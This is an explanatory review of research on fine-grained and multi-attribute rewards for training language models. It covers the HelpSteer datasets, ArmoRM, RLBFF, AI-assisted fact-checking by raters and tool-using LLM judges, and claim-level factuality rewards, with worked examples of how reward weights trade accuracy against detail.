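WebGPT's raters marked the claims in each answer one by one, but its reward model learned only from their overall verdicts. In 2023, researchers began training models on separate scores as well, one for correctness and others for relevance, completeness or clarity. They usually got all the scores from the same people, so it isn't clear that the scores measure different things.

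### Marking errors where they occur

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to highlight mistakes instead of comparing answers. Each question came with passages containing the information needed to answer it. Raters marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. In the rest of the answer, they marked claims that were wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted missing information.

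The researchers used these marks to train three reward models. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons, giving +1 if it detects no problem and −1 if it detects one. The factual model does the same for whole sentences. The completeness model gives the entire answer a single score, which it learned to assign from pairs of answers where one left out less than the other. The total reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy receives each score at the end of the text it applies to, so it can learn which sentence lowered its reward.

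Adding up the scores lets true sentences offset false ones. An answer with two true sentences and one false one gets the same factual total, 0.5, as an answer with one true sentence.

Wu and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-large, with these rewards and trained another copy with ordinary RLHF, using preferences from the same group of raters. Both kinds of rating took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, raters found fewer factual errors in the answers of the model trained with separate rewards. They also judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. They preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and those of the ordinary RLHF model in 24.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary RLHF also greatly reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, as it had for InstructGPT on tasks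 where raters could see the source text.

The researchers then changed only the weight on relevance. The table gives the resulting answer lengths and the shares of text the reward models rated free of problems.

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Relevant parts of sentences | Factually supported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 64% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 43% | 86% |

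A developer who raised the relevance weight to get shorter answers would also have got less accurate ones. Wu and colleagues explain that the relevance model penalised background information, so the policy answered more directly and drew less on the passages. When they removed the factual reward, relevance rose further and the share of supported sentences fell to 64%. Separate scores let developers see and adjust this trade-off, but one policy still writes the whole answer, so a change meant to affect style can also affect accuracy.

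The percentages come from the same imperfect reward models that were used to train the policy. The factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. It did better on direct answers, where it caught more than 80% of the errors, but often erred when a sentence paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. The overall preference model picked the answer raters had preferred only 57.2% of the time, and the completeness model was correct on 70.9% of its own comparisons. Raters also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better, much as Sparrow's raters had agreed more about specific harms.

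### Five scales for one answer

The chip maker NVIDIA tried separate ratings on a wider range of requests in a series of public datasets called HelpSteer. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 raters in the United States scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness was the overall rating. Raters used complexity and verbosity to describe the answer, not to judge its quality, so a 4 for verbosity meant only that the answer was long-winded or very detailed. One person rated each answer.

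For the next version, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters from a pool of about 1,000 score each of 21,362 answers. They measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones.

| Scale | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
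| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Some of the improvement came from clearer instructions, but much of it came from selection. The researchers dropped raters who often disagreed with others, kept only the three closest ratings of each answer, and removed prompts on which the helpfulness scores were too far apart. They discarded about half of the ratings. High agreement on correctness doesn't show that the raters were right, since they may have shared the same mistakes. They could, however, tick a box when they couldn't verify an answer's key information.

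### One impression or two

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness is very high, at 0.94. This is similar to what would result if raters had scored correctness by how much they liked the answer.

By a standard formula for averaged ratings, agreement of 0.79 between individual raters implies a correlation of about 0.92 between the average correctness score of three raters and that of three others. This estimate is rough because the selection inflated the agreement figure. Still, raters' correctness scores predicted their own helpfulness scores about as well as they would probably have predicted another panel's correctness scores, which suggests that the two scales measured almost the same thing.

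The original HelpSteer data show the same pattern. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85, which means that correctness alone accounted for about 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raised this only to the 73.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for all four scales together.

The HelpSteer2 paper, by Wang and colleagues, suggests that correctness came to matter more because stronger models wrote nearly all the answers coherently, so the answers differed mainly in accuracy. This is plausible, and averaging several raters' scores would also have raised the correlation between correctness and helpfulness by reducing noise. But if raters miss as many errors as Hosking and colleagues found, a correctness score that correlates so closely with helpfulness must reflect something besides accuracy.

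Part of the overlap comes from the definition of "correctness", which in both datasets also covered whether the answer included everything the prompt required and carried out the task. The instructions for HelpSteer give the example of a request to summarise a paragraph about blue light in two sentences. One answer only repeats the paragraph's opening sentence, that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. The sentence is true, but the answer gets 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it isn't the summary the user asked for. A developer therefore can't tell from a low correctness score whether an answer is false or merely incomplete.

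Verbosity scores were almost unrelated to helpfulness scores, which suggests that raters didn't let one impression decide every score. This is weak evidence, because a rater who loves an answer has no reason to call it verbose. Coherence is a better test because it makes an answer better, and its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.50. But coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, and with nearly every answer close to the maximum, there was little variation to correlate with helpfulness.

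These correlations can't distinguish spill-over from overlapping definitions or from a real preference for accurate answers. A cleaner experiment would give one group of raters only the correctness scale and another only the style scales, with a known error inserted into half of the answers. If the error lowered the correctness scores but not the style scores, the scales would be separate. None of the HelpSteer papers reports such an experiment.

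### What the extra scores added to training

To use all five scales, NVIDIA trained a model to predict the scores and used it to label a large set of example answers. It then trained a language model to write answers that match a given set of scores, a method called SteerLM. Developers could request a correctness score of 4 and choose any level of verbosity.

In the original HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues tested the scales by leaving out one at a time. Without the helpfulness scale, the model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 0.561 to 0.575, which they take as a sign that training for helpfulness alone may make models less accurate. Without the correctness scale, the TruthfulQA score fell to 0.547. The score on MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, fell from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop from removing any one scale.

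Leaving out the ratings for coherence, complexity or verbosity lowered the TruthfulQA score more than leaving out those for correctness did. Leaving out verbosity lowered it the most, to 0.522. This weakens the case that the correctness ratings were what taught accuracy, because removing them should then have lowered the score the most.

HelpSteer2 provides a direct test of a weighted sum in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues computed the reward as

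0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on a benchmark, rather than deciding for themselves how much accuracy should count. After reinforcement learning on this reward, the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight. The researchers suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. The training method also mattered, since a version trained on pairs of answers, first chosen by helpfulness and then by the same weighted sum, scored 0.633.

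A few months later, NVIDIA found that it could build a good reward model without the separate scales. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on all five scales and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the helpfulness model got 93.0% and the five-scale model 92.4%. Using only one score also meant they didn't have to choose weights to combine the scales.

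The same paper added direct comparisons between answers, in which raters were told to prioritize following the instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. If only one answer was correct, they were supposed to rate it "much better". They could also reject both answers. One example in their instructions has two wrong answers, 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., to the question of what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco.

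By 2025, the main HelpSteer data consisted of overall preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected overall preferences for 40,476 prompts, each with a reason of one or two sentences. They focused on finding better raters, requiring a relevant degree for scientific questions and software engineering experience for code. Raters could search the internet to check claims but couldn't use language models. Agreement after filtering was 0.89. Expert raters with a search engine may well catch more errors than the crowdworkers in earlier studies, but an overall preference still doesn't show how they weighed those errors.

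### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed set of weights treats "When was Netflix founded?" and "What should I name my child?" alike. A reward model called ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), changes the weights to suit the prompt:

reward = w₁(prompt) × s₁ + w₂(prompt) × s₂ + … + w₁₉(prompt) × s₁₉

Each s is the answer's score on one of 19 attributes, and each w is a weight that a small additional network computes from the prompt. This network could give correctness a large weight for the Netflix question and a small one for the baby's name. Engineers call it a "gating" network, but it doesn't withhold reward when an answer is wrong.

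ArmoRM took little compute to train. Its developers kept an existing reward model based on Llama 3 8B unchanged and trained a single added layer to predict the attribute scores. ArmoRM scored 90.8% on RewardBench, close to the 92.0% of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, which was more than 40 times larger. People have since used it for quite different tasks. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025), for example, uses it to score candidate rewrites of a text.

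Some evidence suggests that ArmoRM handles its attributes differently inside the network. *reward-lens* (2026) traced how the preference for the better of two answers builds up across layers. In a reward model with a single score, the preference formed about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality distinguished the two answers. In ArmoRM it formed earlier, and on average earliest for correctness, but the results varied so much between pairs of answers that the order of the attributes is uncertain.

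Because the weights depend only on the prompt, they don't change with what an answer claims. If someone asks for a cheerful toast to a friend who works at Netflix, the reward will probably favour warmth and style. If the toast wrongly says the company was founded in 1995, the claim is as false as it would be in an encyclopedia, but it may lower the reward only slightly.

### A threshold in place of a weight

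*Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta used only one of the two scores as the reward for each reply, rather than adding them, so a high helpfulness score couldn't offset a low safety score. The reward was the safety score if that score fell below a threshold or if developers had marked the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe replies. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score.

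The helpfulness model was also trained on safety comparisons, and helpfulness comparisons made up about a tenth of the safety model's training data. The split, like Sparrow's, didn't separate fact from preference, because the accuracy of an ordinary reply was still part of helpfulness. Still, a developer could apply the same kind of threshold to correctness.

The Netflix answers show what difference this would make. Suppose that raters like the three polished sentences of answer A and don't notice the wrong date, so they give it 4 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence. A separate fact-checker notices and gives it 2 for correctness. Answer B, "1997, in California", strikes raters as curt and gets 2 for helpfulness and 3 for coherence, with 4 for correctness. With NVIDIA's weights,

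A = 0.65 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.00

B = 0.65 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.45 × 3 = 5.85

A scores higher than B despite its wrong date. Raising the weight on correctness above 0.875 would reverse the order, but a large enough difference in style would always restore it. A gate avoids this problem by giving the weighted sum only when every sentence passes the fact check, and 0 otherwise. B then gets 5.85 and A gets 0.

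That assumes a perfect checker. Suppose instead the checker judges each sentence correctly only 77.8% of the time, the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' factual model, and its mistakes are independent and equally likely for true and false sentences. A third answer, C, is A with the date corrected. It is true and well written, and it gets 4 on all three scales, for a weighted sum of 7.60. But C has three sentences, so the chance that the checker passes them all is 0.778³, or 47%.

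| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate, perfect checker | Gate, 77.8% checker (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: polished, wrong date | 6.00 | 0 | 0.81 |
| B: terse, right date | 5.85 | 5.85 | 4.55 |
| C: polished, right date | 7.60 | 7.60 | 3.58 |

Even with the unreliable checker, the gate keeps A in last place. But it now gives B a higher average reward than C, though C is just as accurate and people like it better. Each additional sentence gives the checker another chance to make a mistake, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to say as little as possible. With a weighted sum, a checker's mistake has less effect. If the checker wrongly gave C a 2 for correctness, C would lose 1.60 points and still score higher than B.

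The better rule therefore depends on how reliable the correctness score is. A gate prevents good style from offsetting an error when the checker is accurate, but it penalizes true answers for being detailed when the checker is poor. This problem reappeared when researchers began to compute rewards by automatic fact checking. A gate that tolerated one failed sentence would be fairer to C, but it would also accept A.

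### Yes-or-no principles from written comments

Another weakness of 0-to-4 scales is that one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) replaced the scales with yes-or-no questions in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback). The questions come from comments that people wrote in their own words.

The researchers started with about 40,800 prompts from the HelpSteer3 project, each with two answers and up to three written comments on each answer. A language model, DeepSeek V3, turned each comment into a list of principles with a verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". It also had to quote the words in the comment that supported each verdict, and the researchers deleted principles whose quotations didn't match the comment. They also dropped "partially" verdicts, which made up 13.8% of the total. Three volunteers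 checked 126 of the extracted principles, and their majority verdict agreed with the model's in 88.9% of cases.

The resulting reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and estimates whether the answer satisfies the principle. The user chooses the principle, so the same model can judge either an answer's clarity or its accuracy. The principles were mostly short, general labels, and more than half were single words, such as "clarity". Other developers were writing criteria for specific prompts at about the same time.

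RLBFF reward models reached 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, two tests in which a model has to pick the better of two answers. The JudgeBench score was the highest on the public leaderboard in September 2025. The reward models in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper had reached 82.4% and 73.7%, but versions that wrote out their reasoning did better, so the gap isn't due only to the principles. The researchers also used RLBFF to train the open model Qwen3-32B, which then matched or exceeded OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on three tests of general answer quality.

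RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly measure whether a model can spot the correct answer, so high scores on them are little evidence that it can judge clarity separately. Wang and colleagues therefore built a third test, PrincipleBench, with 487 pairs in which one answer satisfies a given principle and the other doesn't. The principles cover incorrect information, missing information, repetition, awkward phrasing and a few other faults. The researchers included a pair only if all three human raters had agreed on the verdict for both answers.

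They applied a similar rule to the training data, keeping a principle only if every other person who commented on the answer had raised something close to it. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles. The rule makes sense for clarity or tone, because it removes complaints that only one reader would make, but it is harder to defend for facts. If one reader out of three notices that Netflix wasn't founded in 1995 and the others write nothing about accuracy, the rule discards the correction, even though that reader may be the only one who looked up the date.

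## Search tools and AI assistance for people and models that rate answers, 2023 onward

If only one reader in three looks up when Netflix was founded, developers could try to make checking easier. Since 2023, researchers have given raters search results and AI-written fact checks. They have also given search engines to LLM judges, which are language models that rate answers. This help comes from a separate system, whereas in WebGPT and GopherCite it came from the model that wrote the answer.

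### Search results or an explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half the claims were false. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, nearly 1,900 words in all, or ChatGPT's short explanation, based on the same paragraphs, of whether the claim was true.

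People judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. The explanation looks like the better tool overall, but not when the results are divided by whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct. The table gives the percentage of claims that each group judged correctly, including two groups that saw combinations of material.

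| What people saw | ChatGPT's verdict correct | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. Accepting an assistant's mistake that one might have avoided alone is called over-reliance. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, and often said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

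Having ChatGPT argue both sides reduced over-reliance but lost much of the benefit of a correct explanation. ChatGPT could make a good case for a false claim, such as that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by wins, when he actually ranks fifth. Showing the passages with the explanation was not significantly better than showing the passages alone.

By the figures in the table, people judge answers more accurately with explanations than with passages once the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. If people treated a 95% accurate assistant the same way, they would be right about 84% of the time with its explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept most of its mistakes, and a policy trained on their ratings could learn to make them.

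ChatGPT's verdicts were also slightly more accurate than those of the people who read its explanations. If an assistant is more accurate than the raters, the raters' factual judgments are useful mainly where they can correct the assistant's mistakes.

### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for those cases in 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed.

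The fact checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact checker 60.5%. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the fact checker's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same data, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

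They then tried nine ways of showing the fact checker's work, each with a different group of raters. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help. Only one display raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%. It contained the search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict.

This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact checker's hidden verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, raters' accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the fact checker was right. But accuracy with these additions averaged 69.8% overall, which implies that it was only about 45% when the fact checker was wrong.

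Verdicts shown with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Every display warned raters that the information could mislead them, and in a follow-up the researchers offered a bonus for accurate ratings, but neither solved the problem. Showing two full fact checks that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the text was so long that raters ignored it.

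*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar contrast among people who checked AI answers against a document. Those who also saw an AI explanation accepted more answers than those who had only the document, while those who saw the most relevant passages accepted fewer.

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence-only test with more raters, whose majority votes brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part. In a later round, individual raters working without assistance judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. By then the evidence made no significant difference on the hard sentences, and the display with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. The quotations may have helped beginners mostly by giving them what experienced raters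 could find themselves.

### Over-reliance on newer models

The problem persists with more capable assistants. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance in a test of only 122 questions.

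*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, in which people corrected fewer of a model's errors when it helped them. When raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and without confidence scores, the accuracy of three raters' combined answer barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a different method, in which Gemini split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers, accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

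On one set of factual questions, showing Sonnet's candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Because Sonnet produced them without a search engine, this shows the danger of an assistant that answers from memory, not of searching. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups could explain some of the results.

Assistance sometimes works well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who used an AI assistant to check legal cases against a list of requirements generally did better than either unassisted people or the assistant alone. The mistakes they avoided outnumbered those they copied from the assistant. This may be because each requirement is a narrow question, so a reviewer has less to check before disagreeing.

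People who have a search engine may still not check claims independently. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot, but over-reliance persisted. Some checked the chatbot's claims by asking the same chatbot.

### LLM judges that search and run code

An LLM judge can also prefer an answer for its writing and miss a wrong date in it. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) built a judge that uses tools before choosing between two answers.

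The process starts with a domain assessment. A language model responds to a few set questions about each answer, such as whether it contains facts that a web search could check, whether it solves a maths problem, and how likely, on a scale from 0 to 5, a search is to help. The responses determine which tools to run.

For factual text, the system splits the answer into individual facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For example, it might rewrite "It has eight storeys" as "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys." It then runs up to three web searches per fact and marks the fact as true or not. For programs, a code interpreter writes and runs tests, and a version of the same tool checks mathematics.

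Finally, a language model picks the better answer based on the user's request, both answers and the tool results. The tool results don't bind the model, so an answer with a failed fact can still win. If no tool looks useful for either answer, the system falls back to an ordinary LLM judge. If a tool looks useful for only one answer, the system uses the ordinary judge half the time, at random.

The researchers tested fact checking on 100 pairs of long answers written by GPT-4o-mini. They put one to three wrong names, numbers, dates or similar details into one answer in each pair and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, the worse answer gives the tower nine storeys and suggests that sabotage may have helped make it lean.

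An ordinary GPT-4o judge asked only to pick the better answer agreed with the known label 63% of the time, and the tools raised this to 81%. Another used the longer ArenaHard prompt, which told it to write its own answer first for comparison, and scored 78% without tools and 80% with them.

The two results with tools are almost equal because the system with tools fell back to the ordinary judge on only about 2% of the pairs, so the ordinary judge's prompt hardly affected the score. The gains differ because the starting points differ. Better instructions alone raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78%, or 15 of the 18 points that the tools seemed to add to the simple judge. A comparison with only the simple judge would therefore have greatly overstated the value of the evidence. The two-point gain over the judge with better instructions amounts to two pairs out of 100 and could be due to chance.

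Writing its own answer may help GPT-4o recall the correct facts, which would serve as a fact check that takes little compute. The test favours this approach because GPT-4o-mini wrote the original answers, and GPT-4o had probably learned most of the details that the researchers changed. Search should help more with facts that the judge never learned.

Instructions also affected how well the judge used its tools. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without their step-by-step procedure, its judgments didn't notably improve on any of the four datasets they tried. With the ArenaHard prompt, it often failed to give its choice in a readable format.

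Three people judged the same 100 pairs. They called 18% of the pairs ties and agreed with the known label on 76.83% of the rest. The tool-using judge had to pick a winner every time, so a fairer comparison counts each of the people's ties as half right, which gives them about 72%.

Running code helped much more than searching. On difficult programming problems, judges without tools picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, apparently because they favoured GPT-4's wrong solutions over correct ones from another source. With tools, the ArenaHard judge's accuracy rose from 38% to 72%. In mathematics, the tools raised the same judge's accuracy from 88% to 93% on one set of problems but lowered it on another.

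The system also sometimes chose the wrong tool. The researchers examined 30 of its mistakes on general requests and found nine of this kind. In some, it fact-checked two replies to a harmful request and picked the more accurate one, when it should have picked the one that refused. The same difficulty arises when developers route prompts to different rewards during training.

The hardest case for separating fact from preference is a pair in which the less accurate answer is better written. The planted errors don't test this, because the answers in each pair were similar in style. A test of that case would put the errors only in the more polished answer, as with the three sentences that date Netflix to 1995, and measure how often the fact check leads the judge to choose the accurate answer anyway.

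### What a checked rating costs

Si and colleagues paid participants at least $14 an hour. At that rate, judging one claim costs about 24 cents with an explanation and 59 cents with passages, the safer form of help.

Long answers take a long time to check sentence by sentence. In the DeepMind tests of assistance, raters averaged about 14 sentences an hour, or four minutes each. At that rate, one rater would need about 40 minutes for ten sentences, four times as long as WebGPT's raters spent on a whole comparison. Those sentences were difficult for the AI, and raters in the first round, who saw all kinds, needed about two and a half minutes each. Sending people only the sentences on which the fact checker had low confidence reduced the share they rated to 15%. Jain and colleagues don't say how long raters took with each display, so it is unclear whether evidence without a verdict was worth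 any extra time.

Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that tools add cost and complexity but give no figures. A rough estimate based on their procedure is that comparing two answers with ten facts each takes at least 45 calls to a language model and up to 60 web searches. An ordinary judge can make the comparison in a single call. Using tools only for the pairs that need them would save most of this expense when many requests are for jokes or advice, but little when nearly every answer contains facts.

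Spending more time or hiring experts doesn't guarantee accurate labels. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the correlation between time spent and accuracy was only about 0.1. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that experts were unreliable at labelling claims in long AI-written research reports, even in their own fields. Its remedy is to treat the labels as provisional and change them when someone brings stronger evidence, but checking such reports thoroughly takes considerable resources.

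### Checking before or after choosing

Raters who check the facts first can take errors into account when choosing the better answer. The tool-using judge works in this order, and Hosking and colleagues found that people who looked for errors before scoring gave overall scores that matched the errors more closely. But a rater who has just learned that an answer has the wrong date may also dislike its prose more. This makes a separate style score less useful, though it matters little for a single overall rating.

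Choosing an answer before checking its facts keeps the check from influencing the style score. *CompareDR* (2026) describes an LLM judge that scores a research report, requests checks on particular points, and then reviews its scores. Its instructions allow it to change a score only when new evidence alters a factual premise behind that score. Reconsidering the style isn't enough, and failing to find a source doesn't count as finding an error. However, a judge or a person who chooses first may hold on to that choice when the evidence no longer supports it.

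When a rater also has an AI assistant, developers must decide when to show its verdict. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. Shi and colleagues suggest having raters decide first too, but haven't yet tested it.

Asking raters for their preference both before and after they see the evidence would help explain why a false answer wins. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose the polished Netflix answer, and 35 of them still choose it after reading a reliable page that gives 1997. Learning of the error would then lower the answer's lead in reward-model scores by about one point, from 0.4 to −0.6. The 25 who switched had probably missed the error, while most of the 35 presumably forgave it. Some people may change their minds simply because they are asked twice, so the experiment would need a second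 group that rates the answers twice without seeing the page.

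## Rewards for the accuracy of each claim, and the detail they cost, 2023 onward

The tool-using judge built by Findeis and colleagues looks up each fact in an answer, but it only outputs a choice between two answers. Since 2023, other researchers have turned verdicts on individual facts into a score and used it as a training reward. A model can often raise such a score by saying less, and much of the later work is aimed at preventing this.

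### Splitting an answer into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023, and later work followed its approach. A language model splits an answer into claims that each state one fact. A search step finds passages on the subject, and a language model decides whether they support each claim. The score is the share of claims supported. For example, "Reed Hastings and Marc Randolph founded Netflix in California in 1995" makes four claims: one about each founder, one about the place and one about the year. Only the year is wrong, so the sentence scores 75%.

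FActScore was designed for biographies and took its evidence from Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, and runs several searches before deciding whether each remaining claim is supported. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) also searches Google, but extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, which leaves out most opinions and advice.

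These procedures were slow at first. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which Meta researchers first released in 2025, reports that the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. The researchers cut this to under five seconds by checking all the claims at once, which made it practical to score every answer a model writes during training.

Suppose an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them. Its factual precision is F/T, and its detail level is F. A third measure, F1 at K, combines the two:

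P = F/T, R = min(F/K, 1), F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and an answer with no supported claims scores 0. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from answers in a dataset. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K semi-arbitrary and report F itself.

### Training on the more accurate of two answers

The first training methods used these scores to label preference pairs. In FactTune, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt and labeled the more accurate answer in each pair as preferred. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely without fitting a separate reward model. Fact checking thus replaced the rater's judgment, which was reasonable because the prompts came from narrow domains where accuracy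 was the main concern.

FLAME (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to a general assistant. It first classifies each prompt as fact-based or not, then ranks answers by factual precision only if the prompt is fact-based. A request for a poem goes through ordinary preference training, since factual precision is almost useless for judging which of two poems is better.

Removing false claims from an answer usually shortens it, so the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter. A policy trained on such pairs may just learn to be brief. To avoid this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried DPO with pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10% and whose precision differed by more than 10 percentage points. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on accurate example answers. After DPO, average precision on six test sets rose from the original model's 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of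 supported claims per answer rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7. But when GPT-4o judged overall quality, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### Three true claims or eighteen

Suppose a user asks for a history of Netflix. A short answer makes 3 claims, all supported by the evidence. A long answer makes 24, of which 18 are supported. The short answer has a precision of 100% and the long one 75%, so a reward for precision alone favours the short answer, even though the long one contains six times as many supported claims.

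Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. After three true claims, precision is already at its maximum, so another claim can't raise it and a doubtful one will probably lower it. A policy therefore does best by including only the claims to which it assigns the highest probability.

Rewarding completeness alone causes the opposite problem. *Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) describes this in a medical language model that the team trained mainly on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. Once the model met the common criteria, it gained its last few points by adding rarer clinical details, which increased the risk of false claims.

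Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reward precision and detail together, with a third term for relevance:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on the judge's preference. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less than the one before.

With λ at 0.1, and leaving out the relevance term, the two answers score

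short: 3/4 + 0.1 ln 4 = 0.89

long: 18/25 + 0.1 ln 19 = 1.01

The long answer now scores higher. With λ at 0.01, the short answer still leads, 0.76 to 0.75. The order changes when λ is about 0.019, and the formula doesn't determine whether λ should be above or below that value.

The 1 added to T prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also removes much of the short answer's advantage, since an answer with three true claims out of three scores 0.75 instead of 1. Even without the detail term, the short answer leads by only 0.03.

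### Asking a judge whether the answer is still good

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions of the same model with different terms in the reward. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
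|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

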